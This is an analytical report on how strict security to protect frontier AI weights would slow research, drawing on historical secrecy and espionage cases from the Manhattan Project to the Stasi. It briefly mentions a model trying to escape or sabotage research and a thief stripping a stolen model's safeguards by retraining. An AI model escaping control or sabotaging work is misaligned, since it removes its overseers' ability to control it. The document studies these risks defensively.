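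Security measures can also keep out external specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), giving these evaluators deeper access can increase the risk of leaks. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Controlled interfaces and secure document systems reduce these risks, but the company's own staff have to run them, and a busy security team may find it easier to refuse access.

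Isolation does help safety in one respect. Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against a state overlap substantially with defenses against a model that tries to escape or sabotage research. A careful developer would want some of these defenses even if nobody were trying to steal its weights, so not all of their cost should be attributed to preventing theft.

### How automated research changes the sum

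As AI systems take over more of the research, a developer has fewer people to vet, and most of the work can happen inside the secure network without anyone needing the internet or a clearance. Dean's forecast of a tenfold cut in privileged access depends on this. But each remaining human delay holds up more research.

Suppose AI systems do 90 hours of a 100-hour project and people do the other ten, mostly choosing and approving experiments. If security rules double the time people need, the project takes 110 hours, and output falls by 9 percent. If the AI systems then become ten times faster, their 90 hours shrink to nine, so the project takes 19 hours without the security rules and 29 hours with them. The same rules now cut output by 34 percent, and progress by 19 percent under the square-root assumption.

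To avoid this, a developer would have to automate the approvals too or require them only for the riskiest experiments. The draft standard takes the second approach for experiments in confined machines, but testing and signing code that touches the weights could become the slowest step in the research process. Automation may also change the square-root assumption. If a company can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, chips become the main limit, and delays to human staff matter less unless those staff control what the chips do.

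### Expert opinion and missing measurements

Experts disagree about how much these measures would slow research. Some of RAND's 2024 interviewees expected only a slight effect, while Lisa Thiergart expects government-style compartmentalization to impose prohibitive costs. None of them gives a percentage.

In RAND's 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed less about how much strong security would cost than about whether it was worth it. Those who stressed the need for it and those who stressed the expense generally accepted each other's point. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money.

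Some of the disagreement may come from people assuming different schedules. In his proposal for IFP, Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between speed and security but argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. He is right about work such as designing chips or planning buildings, which researchers would barely notice. The slowdown begins when the company starts enforcing the security rules. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* warns that productivity will suffer much more if a company waits until security is critical and then forces its engineers to use whatever it can put together quickly.

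No one appears to have published a controlled measurement of how much strict security slows research at an AI developer, and the existing measurements come from other fields. Anthropic has tested prototype isolated environments, but those tests can't show what would happen if a whole company worked in them.

Asking researchers how much time they lose to security restrictions would be a poor substitute for measuring it. In a 2025 trial described by the programmer Simon Willison, METR gave 16 experienced software developers tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI tools on. Afterwards the developers estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20 percent, but the tools had increased it by 19 percent. Skilled people can be wrong even about whether a change in their working conditions speeds them up or slows them down.

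An AI developer could test its security rules in a similar way, by randomly assigning comparable research tasks to an ordinary environment or a mock secure one and timing them. A few weeks of testing would give a usable estimate of the delay caused by command reviews, signing and the lack of internet access. It would not capture how compartments affect which ideas people have, or how vetting affects who applies for jobs, because those losses could take years to appear.

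## What did earlier secret programs pay for security, and did they keep their secrets?

Some earlier secret programs worked for years under rules like those proposed for AI developers. The largest was the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but lost many of them to the Soviet Union.

### The Manhattan Project's rules

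American physicists began holding back papers on uranium in 1940, and that June the government's uranium committee adopted rules that limited what each researcher could know. The Army took over in 1942 and went much further. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, employees could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as they needed. Small teams worked on separate parts of a task and could not discuss or inspect one another's work.

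The Army applied the same principle to factories and suppliers. It split blueprints so nobody could infer a plant's purpose from one set, and had equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Most workers didn't know what their plant produced, and officials gave staff at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation. Censors checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. Investigators opened offices in 11 regions and sometimes posed as hotel clerks or gamblers.

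Laboratories needed formal agreements to communicate with each other. In June 1943 Groves, Arthur Compton of the Chicago laboratory and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, agreed on what the two sites could tell each other. Only named people could exchange information, and only if it would help the work at both sites. The agreement excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

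Groves relaxed the rules when they threatened the schedule. An Army counterintelligence officer reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. About two weeks later Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project."

The other large exception was inside Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientific staff discuss the whole problem freely, including at a weekly colloquium. In return, they lived on a remote, fenced site where the Army read their mail. The arrangement resembles a weight enclave in that it put the barrier around the site and left people inside fairly free to work.

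### How much time did secrecy cost?

The most quoted estimate is that compartmentalization, which kept scientists in different groups from sharing information, delayed the atomic bomb by 18 months. It comes from Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the project in Chicago and testified to a Senate committee in December 1945. Szilard said American scientists didn't realize they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fueled the Hiroshima bomb, because "the two two's were in a different compartment." According to Leviero's newspaper report of the hearing, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard thought they should have known this by the fall of 1940. British scientists, who could talk to one another, worked it out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard guessed that without the delay, the bomb would have been ready in about the spring of 1944.

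If Szilard was right, the Americans took about 57 months, from October 1940 to the first test in July 1945, to do what they could have done in 39. That would be about 68 percent of their possible speed, close to the most pessimistic illustrative case for an AI developer, which assumes an air gap with strict compartments.

This is probably a high estimate. The mistake Szilard described happened before Groves took charge, so it is weak evidence about the stricter system that followed. It also explains only about nine months of delay, from the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941, unless the late start caused further delays. And Szilard was on bad terms with the Army. In June 1943, when security officers proposed to stop watching him, Groves replied that the investigation should continue "despite the barrenness of the results," according to an account from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific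 information office.

Other scientists complained without giving a figure. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy depressing and thought it made the job much harder. Compton suggested exempting more people from compartmentalization in December 1942, and Oppenheimer worried that Los Alamos had too little contact with the other laboratories. After the war, the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army officers had been right to be unrelenting, but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

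Groves believed that compartmentalization had improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting." Isenstein (1995) reports in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* that the historian Stanley Goldberg came to admire how Groves divided an enormous task into manageable pieces and put them back together. Goldberg credited this approach with letting the United States build the bomb in under three years.

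Groves and the scientists may each have been right about a different part of the project. Isenstein puts its peak workforce at 160,000, and most of those people were building or running plants that others had designed. Construction workers lose little by not knowing what a building is for, but withholding information can greatly hinder physicists who don't yet know which facts matter. AI research is mostly like the physicists' work.

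### Who got through

Compartmentalization greatly reduced the number of people worth recruiting. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American program for Congress, counted about 200,000 people in the American, British and Canadian projects. Only a few hundred of them had the training and access to give away sweeping and vital information.

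Soviet intelligence concentrated on those few hundred. Its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. Britain vouched for him, and the Americans accepted that without making inquiries. In New York he was one of three British scientists with complete access to the work on gaseous diffusion, the process that came to produce nearly all American enriched uranium. He then moved to Los Alamos, and the committee concluded that his colleagues there withheld nothing from him. Stricter compartments would have limited what Fuchs learned but wouldn't have kept him from the design of the bomb, because he worked inside the compartments that mattered most.

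The case of David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, shows the harm from openness more clearly. He worked on molds for the bomb's explosives but learned far more than his duties required, and he passed on a diagram of the bomb. The committee thought his information was worth little compared with that of Fuchs, who understood the physics.

The Manhattan Project's security system caught some spies. Investigators found leaks at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, and the laboratories dismissed the suspects. The Army drafted some of them and posted them where they could do no harm. At Los Alamos, however, the system caught nobody, despite monitoring telephone calls and reading letters (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). British police arrested Fuchs only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables. Theodore Hall, who began spying at 19, remained free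 until his death in 1999. Historians overlooked a fourth Los Alamos spy, the engineer Oscar Seborer, for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Those four and Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who worked in Canada, make at least five spies. If all five had vital access and 500 people had it in total, then 1 percent of that group were spies, about twice the starting rate that Dean assumed for American AI companies. Most had volunteered or agreed to spy out of political conviction, and they had taken little money. Fuchs was known for following security rules carefully, so monitoring for careless behavior would have pointed to other people.

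The Joint Committee gave two main reasons for these failures, apart from wartime haste. Investigators were looking mainly for German, Italian and Japanese agents, since the Soviet Union was an ally. They also had to hide the project's existence, so they watched every employee and gave too little attention to the few hundred who mattered. The system seems to have worked against the Axis powers, since project leaders reported in early 1944 that they had discovered no Axis espionage.

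### What the stolen secrets were worth

The Joint Committee estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. It reasoned that the American project would have been at least that much further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945. The Americans had built three kinds of enrichment plant before learning that gaseous diffusion was by far the best, and Fuchs could spare the Soviets from testing all three. The estimate was partly guesswork, because the committee counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, as a spy, though he may never have been one. It also didn't know about Hall or Seborer.

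Later estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program mostly range from six months to three years. For Fuchs alone, History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites experts who put his contribution at one to two years. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told The Independent that the stolen plans brought the first test forward "by two or three years." His figure carries some weight because he was crediting the spies against his own interest, at a time when, as Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes, Russian scientists and intelligence veterans were bitterly disputing who deserved the credit.

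The first argument for a smaller figure is that a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet program, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the program, about half of them looking for or mining uranium. Soviet scientists had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year because of technical problems. They also produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, even though Fuchs had described the best process.

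If a lack of plutonium delayed the first Soviet bomb, finishing its design early saved little time. In 1945, Khariton's team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, thought had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. That one find seems to have saved about as much time as the low estimates for all the spying. But Fuchs also supplied facts about plutonium that Soviet scientists couldn't measure because they had none. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design, so they didn't have to choose among designs of their own.

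Espionage therefore seems most likely to have saved the Soviets one to two years. Their crash program ran for four years, from August 1945 to August 1949, so it would have taken five to six years without espionage, which makes the saving a fifth to a third.

The Soviet Union also lost much of the value of its stolen secrets through distrust. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 but had no effect for about a year. German armies were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Later, Kurchatov had to hide the source from his own scientists, many of whom thought another Soviet group had done the work. Khariton's designers had sketches but not all of the calculations, so they repeated the American work. Wellerstein thinks this repetition makes it very hard to say how much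 time the spies saved.

Some of the information was wrong. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, and by 1950 American theorists had found those ideas unworkable. Soviet scientists kept trying to build a weapon of that type until early 1954, according to Holloway. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953, used a different idea of their own.

### The shutdown over disks that never existed

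In March 1999, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. After nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information for copying weapons-design software onto portable tapes, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Congress had meanwhile created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and required polygraph tests for some staff. The affair also hurt recruitment, and Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs at the laboratories.

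On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended all but critical operations after staff reported two classified computer disks missing and a laser partially blinded a student. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by Congress's investigative office, describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk and resumed them in stages.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
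|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Office work, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | February 2005 |

Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and Los Alamos had to fix more than 400 of them before work could resume. Some explosive tests continued throughout the shutdown and stayed under special supervision until May 2005. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that the Energy Department also stopped work with classified disks and drives at all its other sites.

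The disks reported missing at Los Alamos had never been created, though someone had recorded bar codes for them, according to NNBW's *'Missing' disks at Los Alamos never existed*, a press report on the Energy Department's investigation. The FBI agreed. The laboratory might have discovered that the disks didn't exist within weeks if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet, according to the Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

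Nobody knows exactly what the shutdown cost. Los Alamos estimated $121 million but left out most support costs. The NNSA estimated an upper limit of $370 million by treating each unit as fully closed until its last activity had resumed. GAO considered neither figure accurate. Auditors couldn't reconstruct the cost because the laboratory had given staff no separate code for recording time spent on the shutdown. The laboratory spent roughly $2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal between three and ten weeks of its budget.

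The lost time did less lasting damage than expected from its cost. Nearly all the affected programs had caught up by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date. It kept the others partly by giving scientists less time to analyze tests or correct a design, which happened to cause no trouble. The laboratory could make up for the delay because its deadlines were years away and it had no competitor. An AI developer with a lead of three to six months would find it much harder to make up for such a delay.

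A seven-month shutdown like the one at Los Alamos would cost an AI company more, wasting about $5 billion for a one-gigawatt data center. A developer could reduce the risk of such a loss by deciding in advance which work may continue during an investigation. At Los Alamos, 89 percent of activities were low-risk and resumed within about a month, and many of them probably never needed to stop.

Taxpayers covered most of the cost of the shutdown. The Energy Department cut the management fee of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, according to *Nuke Lab Fee Slashed* (2005). The cut was the largest of its kind the department had ever made, but it was less than 5 percent of the lower estimate of the shutdown's cost. The government also disputed $14.3 million of the costs. A private AI company would have to pay for a shutdown itself.

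The shutdown did make classified media easier to track. By March 2005 Los Alamos had destroyed about 15,000 disks and drives and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults with specialist staff. RAND recommends similar steps for copies of model weights. But the laboratory's security problems continued. A new contractor took over in June 2006, and that October police found classified documents in a former subcontract worker's home during a drug investigation. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) again listed weaknesses in how the laboratory controlled classified information.

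### Three intruders at Y-12

On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on its outer wall and splashed it with blood, but didn't get inside. Y-12 halted its nuclear operations for about two weeks.

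The fence sensors had worked, but guards were used to false alarms from animals and weather. One important camera had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the activists hammering on the wall assumed the noise was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not immediately treat the activists as a threat.

Los Alamos treated a false alarm as real, and the guards at Y-12 dismissed a real alarm. Both mistakes become more likely as an organization adds controls without keeping them accurate, because somebody has to investigate the errors from each new sensor or inventory. An SL5 site would have many more of these controls than an ordinary data center, and the same tired staff might dismiss alarms from several of its security layers at once.

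### The intelligence agencies' stolen tools

The closest precedent for a theft of model weights is the loss of hacking tools by American intelligence agencies. These tools are computer files that work for anyone who has them, and the people who handled them held top-secret clearances and worked in guarded buildings.

In the spring of 2016, someone copied a large part of the CIA's hacking tools from an isolated network where its programmers developed them. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files in March 2017. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes.

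The agency's internal review in October 2017 estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide because the network did not log what its users did. Programmers shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments. The reviewers blamed a culture that put building new tools ahead of protecting them. They admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them, the agency might still not know.

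A limit on outgoing data would have helped only if the CIA had enforced it on drives as well as network cables. Under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, which includes discs and paper, removing 180 gigabytes would take almost four months and removing 34 terabytes would take more than 56 years.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also lost secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computers, copied a huge number of classified documents in 2013. Another contractor, Harold Martin, took secret material home for about two decades, and investigators seized roughly 50 terabytes of data after arresting him in 2016. In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Officials have never publicly explained how the group obtained them.

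Outsiders could use these files almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union had needed four years of industrial effort to use the stolen bomb design. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Within about four weeks, it was spreading WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

These cases are the best evidence against assuming that an air gap and security clearances are enough. They are weaker evidence that SL5 would fail, because the CIA's development network lacked measures RAND requires well below that level, such as central copies that staff can't open directly. They also show that an organization with a large budget and expert knowledge of computer espionage can neglect its own controls when they interfere with its work.

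### How far the comparison with AI goes

In the Manhattan Project and at the intelligence agencies, the serious losses came through people with legitimate access, and the organizations discovered the worst losses late or by accident. An AI developer should expect the same, and should judge its vetting less by whether it has caught anyone than by how much one employee could steal undetected.

The atomic cases are a better guide to losing algorithmic insights than to losing weights, because Fuchs could carry the main idea of the bomb in his head. A thief who got the weights would also avoid most of the work that slowed the Soviet program. Ord (2022) divides the making of the bomb into steps that include obtaining uranium and graphite, running a reactor and separating plutonium, and stolen documents could not replace any of them. Fuchs's reports also had to be tested for errors, whereas a thief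 can run a stolen model and see what it does. The thief would still need chips, which are a physical bottleneck somewhat like uranium, although a country can have large numbers of chips before the theft.

Wartime staff also accepted restrictions that AI researchers might refuse. Most Manhattan Project workers knew little about what they were protecting, and officials asked them to accept secrecy largely on faith and out of loyalty to the soldiers at the front. The Army could draft a suspect and send him to a remote post, whereas a company can only dismiss him, and he may then join a competitor. When Condon left, he returned to other war work because no rival American laboratory was building a bomb. If an AI company's best researchers leave over security rules, they take their knowledge to its competitors, so the rules could cause some of the leakage they are meant to prevent.

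An AI developer has an easier task than Groves did in two respects. Frontier models are public knowledge, so the developer doesn't have to keep 200,000 people from mentioning the project and can concentrate on the few hundred with the most access. The developer also knows which states are likely to be interested, whereas the Army spent much of its effort looking for German spies while agents of the Soviet Union, then an ally, were working at Los Alamos.

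## What do measured studies show about secrecy and theft?

Estimates of how secrecy and spying affected the first atomic bomb projects come mostly from the judgment of people who were there. Researchers have since measured both effects in other fields, using records of research grants, patents and stolen documents. None of these studies covers AI, but they give some idea of how much strict rules can hinder research and how much a thief can gain.

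### Guarding an object

The nearest measured case to guarding a weights file is the US system for guarding dangerous germs. After anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001, two laws, from 2001 and 2002, restricted who could possess the most dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories had to register with the government, limit access to people who needed it, and submit those people for a security check. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an estimate that the rules would cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

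Dias and colleagues (2010) measured the laws' effect on research by counting the papers published on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of research funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws didn't cover. Morse (2015) reviews their study in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Share remaining |
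|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 65% |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became about a third less productive, so the laws can't explain the whole decline. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, the remaining loss is 73 percent for anthrax and 34 percent for Ebola.

Even these adjusted figures probably exaggerate the effect of the laws. Funding for both subjects rose steeply after 2001, and new money takes years to turn into papers because laboratories must first hire people and buy equipment. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues didn't account for changes in the type of research, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and experiments in high-containment laboratories. The total number of papers went up, so the field as a whole didn't slow down, but it became much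 more expensive.

The laws applied equally to both germs but harmed anthrax research far more. This may be because Ebola research already took place in laboratories of the highest security class, so the new rules changed it less. If so, how much a security program harms research depends heavily on how strict the rules were before it.

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that paperwork had doubled the time some researchers needed for their work, and that research money had gone to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said that clearance for its highest-security area took about a month in 1998. By the time of the study, new staff needed six to nine months before they could begin training in a less secure area. For somebody who stays three years, the midpoint of that range, seven and a half months, is about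 a fifth of the job, though they can do other work in the meantime.

In a later survey, 93.4 percent of the researchers said the government should regulate these germs. It is harder to tell whether the rules prevented any thefts, because nobody kept comparable records before the laws. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and one confirmed loss.

### Hiding an idea

A developer that compartmentalizes its algorithmic insights hides ideas from people who could build on them. The US Patent Office did the same with private inventors' ideas during the Second World War, when it ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, about one in every 25 filed, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who received an order couldn't obtain a patent, disclose the invention without permission, or appeal. The office lifted nearly all the orders on November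 30, 1945.

Gross (2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*) identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, leaving out those from the Manhattan Project. Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime applications that the office had made secret. After adjusting for how often each firm had patented before the war, a firm whose applications in a technical field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost no secret applications. The difference was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the difference in the late 1940s was 67 points.

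Few firms lost everything, however. On the same estimate, a firm with a tenth of its applications secret would have been under 3 percentage points less likely to patent in the field. Companies that did research for the government's wartime science office showed no detectable loss. They had a customer for their secret work, and they could ask permission to share it with approved suppliers.

Gross also measured how secrecy affected later inventions. Because the office lifted the orders all at once, a patent filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation, after adjusting for ordinary patents from the same years and fields. The gap came mostly from inventions filed three or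 four years later and then faded. Longer secrecy therefore seems to have delayed further work but not ended it.

Secrecy also kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

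The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Those from secret patents began to spread through other patents and books only in 1945. This is good evidence against public leaks, but it doesn't show whether spies stole the inventions, because spies would have had no reason to publish what they learned.

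The main uncertainty is what the affected firms did instead of patenting. Some may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, in which case research fell less than patenting did. Gross thinks a real loss of research is more likely, because the firms that stopped patenting were small, and large firms are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets. The damage to the country's total output of inventions may still have been limited, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

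### What the thieves gained

The best data on a thief's gains come from East Germany. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of the technical information its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the state's collapse by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of this information between 1970 and 1989 with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), they estimated the effect of 151,627 items on 16 sectors.

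Glitz and Meyersson tested whether an East German sector caught up with its West German counterpart faster after the Stasi had received more information about it. A one-standard-deviation increase in information received, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points over the next three years. The working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the estimates in more detail.

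The Stasi might have sent more spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To test this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the variation from informants already in place in 1970, and another using only the variation from informants who stopped reporting. Both estimated effects were larger than the main estimate. Glitz and Meyersson also found almost no relationship between the stolen information and productivity in 18 other developed countries, which never received it.

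The published version estimates that East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower in 1989 without the spying. The American Economic Association gives the return as roughly €10 billion a year. The Stasi's science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988, so the return was nearly €40 million a year for each of them. This leaves out the informants and the factories that had to use the information, but the program would have been a bargain even if the estimate were ten times too high.

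The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In the 2017 version, the average gap between West and East was 189 percent and would have been 6.3 points wider without spying, which implies a gain of about 2 or 3 percent. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the gap would have been 9.5 percent wider. The published figure deserves the most weight because it comes from the final analysis, but the estimate changes enough between versions to show that it depends a lot on how the economists build the comparison.

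The effect also varied widely between sectors. In electronics, the 2017 version put the gap at 416 percent and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was greatest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level.

Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, since sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying that espionage is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader." East German engineers copied IBM's leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, but in the late 1970s and 1980s they struggled with advanced memory chips, which took far more resources to develop.

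The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli are more skeptical about theft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation "no longer saves time or money." Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to match American fighter jets. In an article for War on the Rocks, they explain that a tiny flaw in a modern weapon can make the whole system fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they write that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Stolen blueprints don't include the skill that engineers acquire over years of testing.

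This argument comes from case studies of some of the hardest machines to build, and it includes no estimate of how much time a theft saves. Technology bought or stolen abroad was an important reason China's defense industry improved greatly in the two decades before 2018. Still, the two lines of work are fairly consistent. East Germany gained most where its engineers already knew nearly enough to do the work themselves, and Gilli and Gilli describe what happens when that knowledge is missing.

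### What the victims lost

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage, 79 percent of them attributed to China. Most victims were American firms, often industry leaders. Within five years of a successful theft, a victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 percent lower than expected based on other firms in the same industry, and the losses lasted up to ten years.

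In 38 cases, the thief was caught before delivering anything. Those firms suffered no detectable loss, which suggests that successful theft caused the decline and that spies weren't just picking firms already in trouble. This evidence is stronger for revenue than for research spending, where the data are too noisy to separate successful from failed thefts.

The results for whole industries are harder to believe. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60 percent over ten years, an effect that Kao and Tadepalli themselves call surprisingly large. Chinese exports in those sectors showed no net gain after successful thefts but rose after failed ones, so other differences between the sectors are probably affecting the result.

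The sample also contains only cases that became public, which are probably more serious than the typical theft. The revenue losses came entirely from cases where the victim claimed above-average damages. Some of the thefts had little to do with technology. In one, an employee of an American sprinkler maker gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor.

Kao and Tadepalli also tested whether victims became more secretive and found no sign of it. The firms applied for at least as many patents per dollar of research, and worked with foreign inventors as often, as before. The firms may have decided that openness was worth the risk, though patent records can't show whether they improved their computer security.

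### How far the results apply to AI

These estimates measure different things, so nobody can simply subtract one from another.

| Study | What changed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dias and colleagues | Papers per dollar under the germ laws | 34% to 73% lower, after adjusting for the unregulated bacterium |
| Gross | Chance of patenting in a field where all of a firm's applications were secret | 27 points lower; no detectable loss for government contractors |
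| Glitz and Meyersson | The thief's productivity after 20 years of spying | About 15% higher; 2% or 3% in an earlier version |
| Gilli and Gilli | Time and money saved by copying advanced weapons | Little or none; no numerical estimate |
| Kao and Tadepalli | The victim's revenue and research spending after five years | About 40% lower |

The losses under the germ laws probably overstate how much protecting weights alone would slow AI progress, because paperwork doesn't slow down an AI developer's chips. If the adjusted figures stood for lost staff output, and progress grew with the square root of staff output, Ebola-sized losses would leave progress at 81 percent of its old rate and anthrax-sized losses would leave it at 52 percent. The first is close to the illustrative case of an AI developer that does most of its research behind an air gap, and the second is worse than any of the illustrative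 cases. But the laws left researchers free to use the internet, discuss their results and publish them. SL5 would restrict all three, so the losses may understate how much the full regime would slow progress.

Gross's study is a better guide to compartmentalizing insights, but its largest losses may not apply to AI companies. A small firm that could neither sell nor patent its invention lost its reason to continue. An AI company can keep a training method secret and still earn money from the model, so its position is more like that of the government contractors. The delay to later inventions is more relevant, because three or four years, though modest for postwar industry, would be far longer than any AI developer's lead.

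The East German estimate could be too low for stolen weights. Engineers had to understand a stolen document, adapt it to local factories and often build new equipment before it raised output, whereas a thief with enough computers can use stolen weights at once. Gilli and Gilli's argument is also weak for weights, because a digital copy has no manufacturing flaws. It remains strong for a thief who steals training methods, or who wants to build a better model from the stolen one.

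The East German estimate may also be too high for AI weights. East Germany was under a trade embargo and had few other ways to get Western technology. A Chinese developer can read published research, download open-weight models and train on the outputs of American ones, so theft adds less to what it could get anyway. The Stasi also received a steady stream of new material for 20 years, while a thief of weights may get only one model. However, East Germany gained most where it was close to the frontier, as the leading Chinese developers are.

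Kao and Tadepalli's figure probably overstates the commercial loss to an AI developer. Revenue fell most in industries that spent relatively little on research, where a single technology can stay valuable for years, but a frontier model loses its value much faster. Research spending fell only in industries with many competitors, and frontier AI has few. A state that secretly used stolen weights for its own research might take no customers from the developer, so the developer's revenue wouldn't reflect the damage to its lead.

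## How much lead would stolen weights give a rival?

The gain from stealing a model's weights depends mainly on how far behind the thief was and how many chips it has. Researchers have measured both for China, the rival that most American proposals focus on. The gain also depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing, which in China's case is a great deal.

### What the thief gets

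A thief with enough chips can use the model at once, remove its safeguards with some further training, and train it on the thief's own material, such as military documents.

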